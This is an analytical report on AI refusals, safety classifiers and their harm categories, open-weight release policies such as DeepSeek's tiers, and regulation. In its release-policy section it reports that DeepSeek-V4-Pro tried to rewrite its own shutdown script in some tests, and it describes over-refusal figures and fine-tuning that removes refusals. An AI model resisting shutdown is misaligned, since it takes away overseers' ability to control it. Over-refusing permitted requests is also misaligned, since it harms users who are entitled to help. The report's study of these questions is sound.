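| Koala 13B (open-weight) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
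| Llama 13B (open-weight, pretrained only) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, users sending risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The two GPT-4o results come from identical weights, so how users react to a refusal depends partly on who is asking. The positive figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't mean users were satisfied with the refusals. In that group, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request, and many other users sent an empty message to make the model try again. Users who left a chat didn't necessarily give up either, since someone who opens a new chat and repeats the question counts as having abandoned the first one.

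The method assumes that the prompt and its risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A jailbreak phrase that affects whether the model refuses but isn't captured in the statistics would break that assumption. The method also works worst on the strictest models. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The open-weight models that Kireyev could measure are early ones from public demonstrations in 2023, and they don't include Qwen or DeepSeek.

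These losses affect the developer of an open-weight model only indirectly. If users leave the health app after a refusal, the company that runs it can see this in its logs, but the model's developer receives no data from a self-hosted copy. The developer does see leaderboards and public complaints, like those that preceded Meta's withdrawal of its default system prompt for Llama 2. Rankings may therefore influence the refusals a developer builds in more than lost users do, even though a few refusals have only a small effect on a ranking.

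Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to model which systems people choose when some might refuse. Closed models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. Developers of these weaker models gain by refusing less than the market leader, so competition pushes their defaults away from the leader's. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that applying the same moderation policy to every model could remove this advantage and increase the closed models' market share.

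## Comparisons of safety classifiers and their harm categories

If a company finds that a model answers requests it should refuse, it can add a guard model without changing the original model's weights. The guard model has its own default list of harms and dividing line between safe and unsafe.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Llama 2 7B was trained solely to classify conversations. Each request to the guard has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of harm categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

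Behind that one word is a probability. If z is the model's raw score for a word, then

p = exp(z<sub>unsafe</sub>) / [exp(z<sub>safe</sub>) + exp(z<sub>unsafe</sub>)].

The deployer chooses a threshold τ and treats the message as unsafe if the guard's score p is at least τ. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as example settings. If the guard gives the health app's answer about paracetamol a score of 0.4, the app blocks the answer at a threshold of 0.3 but sends it at 0.5.

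Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes the same method for a later version. But some software, such as a Mozilla library documented under the title *Llama Guard*, returns only the verdict, so developers who use it cannot set a threshold.

According to *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's safety classifier checks a message against one written rule at a time, such as a ban on hate speech. The score is the probability that the classifier outputs "Yes" when prompted to judge whether the message breaks the rule. For an overall verdict, Google takes the highest score across all the harms. Scoring each harm separately lets a deployer be strict about self-harm and relaxed about swearing, but it requires running the classifier once for each harm.

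Deployers can also edit the list of harm categories. Inan and colleagues took training examples that violated a category, deleted that category from the request and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that Llama Guard would learn to ignore unlisted harms. A health app could therefore delete the category for medical advice.

It's less clear how much rewriting the category list affects Llama Guard's results. On a test set from OpenAI, it scored 0.837 out of 1 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's, on a measure that combines accuracy at every threshold. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872. Perhaps the guard mostly kept applying what it had learned in training, or most messages would get the same label under either company's list.

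### From six categories to the MLCommons list

Inan and colleagues wrote Meta's original six harm categories because no standard existed, and they presented them as a "sample taxonomy".

Four months later, MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, published a candidate. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines 13 hazard categories and provides tests for seven of them. Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, who co-wrote the Llama Guard paper, also worked on this list.

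Meta then adopted the MLCommons categories. Its documentation describes the Llama Guard 3 models as following them, and NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* page describes Llama Guard 4 as based on them, with one added category for the abuse of tools that run code. The full MLCommons benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) treats election information as a kind of specialised advice, while Llama Guard lists it separately.

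| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Violent crimes; hate | The same two |
| Sexual content | Sexual content; sex crimes; child exploitation | The same three |
| Guns and illegal weapons | Indiscriminate weapons; otherwise part of non-violent crimes | The same |
| Controlled substances | Part of non-violent crimes | The same |
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | The same |
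| Criminal planning | Violent and non-violent crimes | The same |
| None | Defamation; privacy; intellectual property; specialised advice | The same four |
| None | Elections | Part of specialised advice |
| None | Code interpreter abuse (not in the smallest Llama Guard 3) | None |

Similar names can conceal different rules. Meta's default description of specialised advice tells the guard that a model should not produce specialised medical advice at all. AILuminate accepts such advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and tells the people who label responses not to judge whether the advice is true. Suppose we count the paracetamol limit as medical advice:

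| The health app's reply | Meta's description, read literally | AILuminate's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, no disclaimer | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Correct dose, with advice to ask a pharmacist | Unsafe | Acceptable |
| Wrong dose, with advice to ask a pharmacist | Unsafe | Acceptable |

AILuminate's rule is understandable for a benchmark, since few labellers can check medical facts, but a health app that copied it would guard against the wrong thing. In practice, an answer giving the correct dose might pass under either rule, because AILuminate also allows common knowledge and a trained guard model may not apply Meta's wording literally.

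The move to a shared list also dropped a useful rule. Llama Guard's 2023 policy on self-harm classed any reply to someone who expressed an intent to harm themselves as inappropriate unless it linked to health resources. The descriptions in Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and AILuminate forbid only content that enables, encourages, excuses or endorses self-harm, so they allow a supportive reply without those links.

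AILuminate gives developers a reason to use its categories. It grades a system from "Poor" to "Excellent" on 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each category, so a guard trained on the same categories should help a system earn a better grade. MLCommons uses several AI models together to grade responses and keeps their identity secret, partly so that nobody can use them as a guard and get a perfect score. The models it considered as graders included Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

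### Which guards share a list, weights or data

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard on 11,000 labelled examples. It kept Llama Guard's prompt format but replaced the harm categories with 13 main ones and nine rarer ones, partly because Meta's list didn't separate violence from hate, or sexual content about adults from sexual content about children.

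For the next version, NVIDIA started again from Llama 3.1 8B. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) drew on the harm categories of Llama Guard, MLCommons, OpenAI and Google's Perspective service, but kept some of its own, such as profanity and threats. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 comes from this work.

Google wrote its own list of six harms for ShieldGemma but reported results for only four. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image safety classifier that covers three harms. Granite Guardian also uses IBM's own list, which covers harmful content as well as answers that the supplied documents don't support.

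Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine harm categories, one of which, jailbreaks, applies only to what users write. None covers medical advice, so the dose question could only fall under self-harm. Another category covers politically sensitive topics, which the report defines as demonstrably false information about governments, history or public figures. On Alibaba's in-house test of such prompts in Chinese, Qwen3Guard-8B in its strict mode scored 88.6 out of 100, Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8 and NVIDIA's guard scored 5.7. Outsiders would need to see the prompts to know whether the guard flags falsehoods, as the definition implies, or just sensitive subjects.

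| Guard | Starting weights | Main categories | Relation to the MLCommons list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Llama 2 7B | 6 | Came before it |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Uses it, with one addition |
| Aegis (2024) | Llama Guard | 13 | Based partly on Llama Guard's original six |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | Draws on it |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | 6 | Separate |
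| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | 9 | Separate |

Meta, NVIDIA and Google have separate lists of harm categories, but all three trained their safety classifiers partly on prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data. Each company relabelled the prompts under its own policy, and Meta never released its labels, so the common source could affect which harms the training data covers more than how the classifiers separate safe from unsafe content.

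One classifier's line between safe and unsafe can spread to another through labelling. For AEGIS2.0, NVIDIA used AI models to judge whether responses were safe, and chose the combination that agreed best with WildGuard, a safety classifier from the Allen Institute for AI. WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B, according to *ExpGuard* (2026), and GPT-4 generated 85% of its training data. Comparing category lists would miss this influence because WildGuard doesn't label categories.

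Researchers also use safety classifiers to judge other models. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, relies on Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which labels a response as safe, unsafe or controversial and identifies the type of harm and whether the model refused. A developer that trains its model to do well on such a test trains it towards Alibaba's safety policy.

Alibaba used a smaller Qwen3Guard model to reward Qwen3-4B during training. When the reward depended only on the guard's verdict, the model refused 96.6% of the test prompts, most of which were harmful. When Alibaba also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model refused 5.3%. With this second reward, one judge rated 86.5% of the model's responses as safe, while WildGuard rated 98.1% as safe. Training can therefore build a guard's boundary between safe and unsafe content into a model's weights,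 where a deployer cannot change it with a setting.

### What strict and loose settings decide

Wang and Li's comparison from October 2025 shows how much depends on the dividing line. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged messages that the dataset labels unsafe) and recall (the share of messages labelled unsafe that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

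The table gives scores out of 100 for prompts in English. "Aegis" is NVIDIA's 2024 dataset, and ToxicChat contains real conversations with chatbots.

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5 | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
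| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| OpenGuardrails | 82.0 | 86.6 | 79.1 |

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard is the best guard on Aegis and the worst on OpenAI's set. In loose mode, its score falls by 15.4 points on Aegis and rises by 12.5 on OpenAI's set. Both modes use the same weights, and the only difference is that strict mode counts messages the model labels "controversial" as unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe.

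Strict and loose modes can score very differently on the same test because they treat borderline messages differently. Suppose a test has 40 clearly harmful messages, 40 clearly harmless ones and 20 borderline ones, and the guard is always right about the clear cases. If the test's makers labelled the borderline messages unsafe, strict mode gets an F1 of 100. Loose mode has perfect precision but finds only 40 of the 60 unsafe messages, so its F1 is 80. If they labelled the borderline messages safe, the two results swap. Neither mode is more accurate in general, and the scores mostly depend on whether the guard's user and the test's makers agree about borderline cases.

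NVIDIA had found nearly the same thing a year and a half earlier. Its labellers could mark a message "Needs Caution", and it trained a defensive version of its guard to treat those messages as unsafe and a permissive version to treat them as safe. The defensive version scored 85 on Aegis and 68 on OpenAI's set, while the permissive version scored 76 and 77. On the measure that combines all thresholds, the two tied on Aegis and differed by only 0.003 on OpenAI's set, so they ranked messages by risk about equally well but differed in how risky a message had to be before they marked it unsafe.

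Alibaba built the "controversial" label from disagreement between models, not between people. It split its training data into two halves and trained a strict classifier and a loose one on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. It then used each pair to label the other half, and marked a message "controversial" where the two classifiers disagreed. (The report contradicts itself on which mix makes a classifier strict.) The data's original labels also came largely from Qwen models, with a small set of human labels as a reference. Alibaba's choices therefore partly determine how many messages count as "controversial", and a deployer can only accept or reject the whole category.

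Wang and Li argue that a numerical threshold is better because it allows intermediate settings. They also say that Qwen3Guard can't offer one because its verdict is part of a longer text. That seems too strong, since a programmer could read the probability of the word that carries the verdict, though Alibaba might not have trained the model to make that probability meaningful.

Wang and Li, who are promoting a rival safety classifier, say Qwen3Guard has 28 harm categories, but Alibaba lists nine. The scores they report for Qwen3Guard match Alibaba's to the decimal place, so the two tables probably contain the same measurements and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

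Alibaba's report gives Qwen3Guard-8B a headline average of 90.0 on seven English prompt tests, but that figure uses the better-scoring mode, strict or loose, for each test. A deployer has to choose one mode without knowing which dataset its users' prompts resemble. With the mode fixed, the averages are 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older guard.

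The choice of mode matters more for prompts than for responses, where the two modes never differ by more than 6.3 points on the seven English tests. Alibaba suggests that some dataset makers let borderline questions through because they expect the model to answer safely, while others want to block them. If the health app used a strict guard on questions, it could block the worried parent's question before the model answered. If it used the strict guard only on answers, the parent would still get a careful reply.

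### Policies written by the deployer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also released in October 2025, has no default list of harm categories because the deployer writes the policy. The health app's policy could allow the dose limits on the package leaflet, forbid discussion of lethal doses, and require a crisis line whenever the user has mentioned wanting to die. That last rule would restore what Llama Guard's categories lost after 2023, and the company could change it in an afternoon.

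This removes the default list, but someone still has to write the policy. A hospital may have staff who can do it, but a two-person company will probably copy an example. If thousands of companies copy the same example, its author has set a default without training a model or winning a standards contest.

Llama Guard's history makes this plausible. Its original six categories were also only a sample, yet NVIDIA used them as one starting point for its own list. People evidently don't always edit the categories when they can. Llama Guard has accepted edited categories from the beginning, but Mozilla's library applies the standard 14 to every message.

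A copied policy would still be a better default than a trained one, because the deployer can read it and see what it leaves out. But the model's training would set part of the default too. If a policy forbids content that "encourages" self-harm, for example, training determines whether a sad song counts. Researchers could measure how much companies copy by comparing the policies they use with published samples, and how much training matters by giving several models the same policy and checking how often their verdicts differ. Until someone compares companies' policies with the samples, we can't tell whether written policies have made moderation more varied.

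### A child who discloses abuse

Safety taxonomies that share categories can also have the same gap. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, read the definitions of 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks, including Llama Guard, AILuminate, ShieldGemma and Aegis, to see what each describes. Of the 144 that were clear enough to classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child telling the model that another person is hurting them.

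These lists include child abuse, but as something a model must not encourage or depict. Llama Guard's definitions cover content that AI models should not create, even when it is checking a user's message. Suppose a child asks for help with homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Nothing in her message encourages violence, so Llama Guard would probably label it "safe", and the app would continue helping with the homework.

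Egal and Taskin sent five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open, non-leading question that experts on interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. This small test of finished products can't show that the missing category caused the poor responses, since a model can learn to respond well to disclosures of abuse without a guard.

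Sharing a list doesn't seem to have created the gap, since Google and Microsoft wrote their own categories and left out the same thing, probably because all these companies were trying to stop their products from producing bad content. But a common list could make the gap harder to notice. A developer that trains a guard on the MLCommons categories and then tests it on AILuminate will see no sign that anything is missing. The list could also help spread a correction, because if MLCommons added a category, every developer that follows the list would have a reason to add it too.

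Adding the category wouldn't be enough. Children often complain about their parents, and real disclosures of abuse are rare. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 discloses abuse, and a guard catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag about 209, of which only 9 would be real disclosures. Egal and Taskin also point out that the guards they examined flag a message so that the app can block or refuse it, which is the worst response to a child asking for help. Telling a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. A useful category would therefore need to trigger a different action, which no standard label does.

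### How far the lists have converged

The evidence so far only weakly supports the economic prediction that category lists would grow more alike. Meta adopted the MLCommons list and NVIDIA borrowed from it. But Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, published about eighteen months after the list appeared, has nine categories of its own. The AILuminate paper has authors from Meta, Google and NVIDIA but none from Alibaba. Google gave ShieldGemma a separate list even though it had people on both MLCommons projects.

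The classifiers' lists of harm categories cover many of the same subjects, and nearly all include violence, sexual content and self-harm. They differ in whether they cover medical advice, politics and profanity, and in what is prohibited under the headings they share.

Convergence is weak partly because testers can compare guards whose lists differ. Every score in the comparison above uses only "safe" and "unsafe", so a guard with nine categories can be compared with one that has 14. This removes much of the pressure to agree on a list, but it also gives a guard full credit for flagging a message for the wrong reason. When Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard on OpenAI's individual categories, it did worse than on the safe-or-unsafe verdict, partly because Meta's single category for violence and hate covered several of OpenAI's.

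The prediction that thresholds would stay different has proved more accurate. Aegis and Qwen3Guard each come in a strict and a loose form that share the same categories. Their developers probably would not have built both forms if all customers wanted the same threshold.

All this evidence concerns what developers publish. Nobody has published data on how many apps use a guard, which guard they use, whether they edit its categories or what threshold they set. Download counts don't separate people who use Llama Guard to score a benchmark from people who use it to protect the public. Software choices could also keep an old guard in use. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for the larger Llama Guard 3 models, but Mozilla deliberately leaves it out of its library because the model's image-processing software is different.

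Hosting companies hold some of the missing data. Microsoft knows how many customers have left its four-category filter at the default setting, and that number might be better evidence of what users experience than any comparison of open-weight guards. Researchers could more easily search public code for projects that send Meta's 14 categories unedited or never set a threshold, although private company code might look quite different.

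## Release policies, public standards and disclosure records

Publishing a model's weights is the one safety decision its developer can't revise later. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale, which explains how it makes that decision. By the next day the document had disappeared from the company's website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that relies on copies users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it, so the document is better evidence of what the company was willing to commit to than of what it does now.

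### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of risk. In the table, the definition of loss of control follows 赵鹏超 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, and the definitions of the other three follow 观察者网.

| Risk | What DeepSeek tests for |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Ability to launch large-scale attacks |
| Chemical and biological | Making such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use |
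| Harmful manipulation | Persuading or deceiving large groups of people, or decision-makers with great influence |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model; includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking |

A model's ordinary refusal behaviour, such as how it answers the health app's question about paracetamol, does not affect whether DeepSeek releases the model.

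For each risk, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘晓洁, 2026) illustrates the difference between ability and tendency by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to from one that does.

The available safeguards depend on how people access the model. DeepSeek therefore assesses its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, and approval for one doesn't cover the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek has to repeat the tests without the service's filters.

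This makes sense, since the filters on R1's service removed most of its unsafe answers. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without filters and 12% with them. But testing the unmodified weights doesn't cover the worst case, because people can also train the model to stop refusing.

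DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk, regardless of its overall ability. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models available only through a controlled interface. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程茜, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

| Tier | Where the model stands on that risk | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
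|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without filters, and consideration of a staged release; approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, plus the committee's approval; otherwise no release |

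In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close a model comes to a level of danger that nobody should accept. It takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five kinds of red line, and each depends on where the model is deployed, who poses the threat and which ability makes the harm possible. A model in the upper two tiers must therefore also stay clear of a fixed level of danger, so the policy isn't purely relative. However, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to assess this, sets no numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin.

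The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them, but they all work for the same company.

DeepSeek also plans to rely on licence terms that cover all four kinds of harm. But it has released most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. Unless DeepSeek changes the licence, this safeguard will have little effect.

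### How a rival's release can lower the tier

Suppose we could score a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks from 0 to 100, and DeepSeek has two models waiting for release, with scores of 65 and 82.

| Situation | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier of the model scoring 65 | Tier of the model scoring 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| A closed laboratory improves its model | 60 | 90 | L2 | L2 |
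| A rival then publishes stronger weights | 85 | 90 | L1 | L1 |

By the end, neither model needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval for this risk, even though the models' capabilities and the policy's wording haven't changed. DeepSeek would still test both models without filters, as it does before any open release.

The usual defence of such a rule is that releasing a weaker model adds little risk. Anyone seeking help with a cyberattack could already download the rival's more capable model. Holding back the model with a score of 65 would prevent very little harm and deprive its users of the benefits. DeepSeek lists several, including faster research, outside scrutiny of the model and the ability to keep data on one's own machines.

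This is a good argument when the two models are substitutes, but they often aren't. The stronger model may be too large for most people to run. If 1,000 people wanted to misuse a model, and 50 of them could run the rival's but 400 could run DeepSeek's, releasing the weaker model would give 350 more people a model they could run. The rival's model might also refuse more often, or be good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Many small contributions to risk can also add up. DeepSeek has to record both a model's marginal contribution and its cumulative one in its risk estimates. This would help if the company did it as carefully for L1 models as for the others.

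The argument also doesn't explain the second row of the table, where the stronger model, at 82, dropped from L3 to L2 because a closed laboratory improved a model that nobody can download. Attackers gained no new weights, so publishing the DeepSeek model would add just as much risk as before. Perhaps DeepSeek uses the closed frontier as a rough measure of how much experience the industry has with models at a given level. That would be a reason for extra caution at the frontier, but a different one from the argument about weaker copies.

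How quickly the bar rises depends on what other developers do. An L1 release can't raise it, because the model is by definition weaker than one people can already download. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rule, each release that raised the bar would have gone through a red-line analysis. But one careless release by a developer with no such rule lowers the tier of everyone else's next model. Alibaba and Tencent, by contrast, recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, according to 观察者网. If they do this before publishing weights, the strongest open-weight model will improve more slowly on that risk, and more of DeepSeek's models will be classified as L2.

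Under the racing account, developers would be expected to relax their limits after a rival's release, and DeepSeek's policy in effect already provides for this. I would not count this as strong evidence of racing, though, because a developer that cared only about preventing harm might also set its limit at the level of the strongest open-weight model.

A better test would be whether the company withholds a model in the upper tiers while a competitor gains customers. Outsiders might be able to tell, because each model card is supposed to summarise the results and give the reasons for the release.

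### Similar clauses in other frameworks

OpenAI also takes its rivals' actions into account, but makes its safeguards harder to loosen. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

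Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The clause is still stricter than DeepSeek's tiers in one respect, because OpenAI has to decide to use it and then acknowledge doing so, while DeepSeek's tier falls without any decision. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Meta and Google DeepMind made looser references to other developers in their frameworks of February 2025. Meta reserved its highest risk level, at which it would stop development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model no longer meets that description once a rival publishes one that can do the same thing. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Although this condition isn't a threshold,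 it lets the company decline to adopt the protocols if the rest of the industry is less careful.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, a developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The developer has to know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a rival's reckless release can't serve as the reference. DeepSeek's policy allows such a reference because it makes the comparison with the strongest open-weight model, whether or not that model's release was wise.

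The code may have had more influence on which risks developers test for. It lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to show how it meets the code, has the same four headings. DeepSeek's list is nearly identical but omits radiological and nuclear weapons, and "systemic risk" is the AI Act's term. DeepSeek's red lines come from a Chinese framework, so any European influence may be indirect. Even so, these lists match much more closely than the harm categories of guard models do.

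### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

DeepSeek's promise to put test results in every model card would be a large change for Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety test results for only 3.6% (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

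| What the developer had published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 models presumably had some disclosure that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a result for the specific model. Timing matters a great deal for open weights, and for 22 of the 31 models, people could download or use the model before they could read its results.

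A count of models gives a small experimental release the same weight as a flagship. A developer that publishes one model in eight sizes may test only the largest, which would make its record look worse than it is. Because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, we can't tell how Meta, Google or Mistral would score on the same measure.

Companies may test their models for safety without disclosing it. DigiTimes relays a report in the South China Morning Post, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of severe risks without releasing the details. Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies are discreet because the authorities watch closely for threats from AI. Sarah Sun, who runs a non-profit on AI governance in Singapore, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments and benefit from them when raising money. Chinese rules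 also require safety testing before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and the results go to a regulator. Many of the 813 models may therefore have gone through some tests, but a developer choosing between them can't see the results.

### How formal rules reach refusals

China comes closest to setting numerical targets for refusals. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services. They require a provider to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The provider then draws at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

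The limit on over-refusal is unusual, and it particularly affects political questions. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing everything that mentions these topics. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

These requirements apply to services, and a file of weights on Hugging Face isn't a service. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise covers companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but not companies that develop a model without offering it to that public. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes Chinese rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in the country, especially on political censorship and monitoring.

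The rules can still affect users abroad, because a developer often uses the same weights for its Chinese service and its open release. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A downloader gets more or less of it depending on how the developer chose to pass the test. Suppose the weights alone refuse 180 (60%) of the 300 questions that a model should refuse, and the service's filter blocks 108 (90%) of the other 120. The service then refuses 288 (96%) and passes if the assessors test the whole service, but a downloaded copy refuses only 180. Another developer could get the same score by training nearly all the refusals into the weights.

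This may help explain why R1 and QwQ-32B handled political questions so differently. Researchers could check this by testing each developer's service and weights on the same questions.

European rules have much less to do with particular refusals. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which could affect whether they publish weights or how they train a model to respond to questions about pathogens. The dose question is well below the level of a systemic risk.

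The AI Act also doesn't impose a model provider's duties on most people who change a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the limit is about 5 trillion. A health company that fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens would use about 1/500,000 of that.

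The guidelines therefore measure the effort behind a change, not its effect on safety. Someone who breaks a model's refusals with ten training examples takes on none of these duties. A company like Anysphere, which turned a Moonshot base model into a coding product, could come much closer to the limit, even if it left the refusals unchanged. Anyone who crosses the limit is responsible only for the modification. The health app's maker may have other duties under the Act's separate rules for AI products, for example if the app counts as a medical device, but those depend on the app's purpose.

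In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not specify what a model should refuse. California's law on companion chatbots is more relevant to the health app's problem. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. A similar rule was removed from Llama Guard's categories after 2023. Because the law puts the duty on operators, the developer of an open-weight model does not need to train this behaviour into the weights.

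### Whether governments should restrict open releases

In both the United States and China, people who want to keep open releases point to what the other country is doing. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that he urged Washington to support American open models, which he presented as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. His argument could still be right even though Meta has commercial reasons to favour open models.

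Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has doubts about restrictions for a more practical reason. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), he argues that limits on American developers are unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. This applies the argument about weaker copies to a country instead of a company. Like that argument, it holds only as long as somebody else keeps publishing models that are at least as capable.

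In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego suggests that as open-weight models approach the cyber and biological risks of the leading closed ones, China may decide, as the US might, that they are too dangerous to release. He compared them with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first restricted to selected American organisations because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself.

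Webster thinks Beijing hasn't settled its policy on open weights. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but in the same speech he asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. The government could stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because the authorities already monitor the platforms that reach large numbers of people, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. But the government also has to weigh the investment, talent and foreign goodwill that open models bring to Chinese companies.

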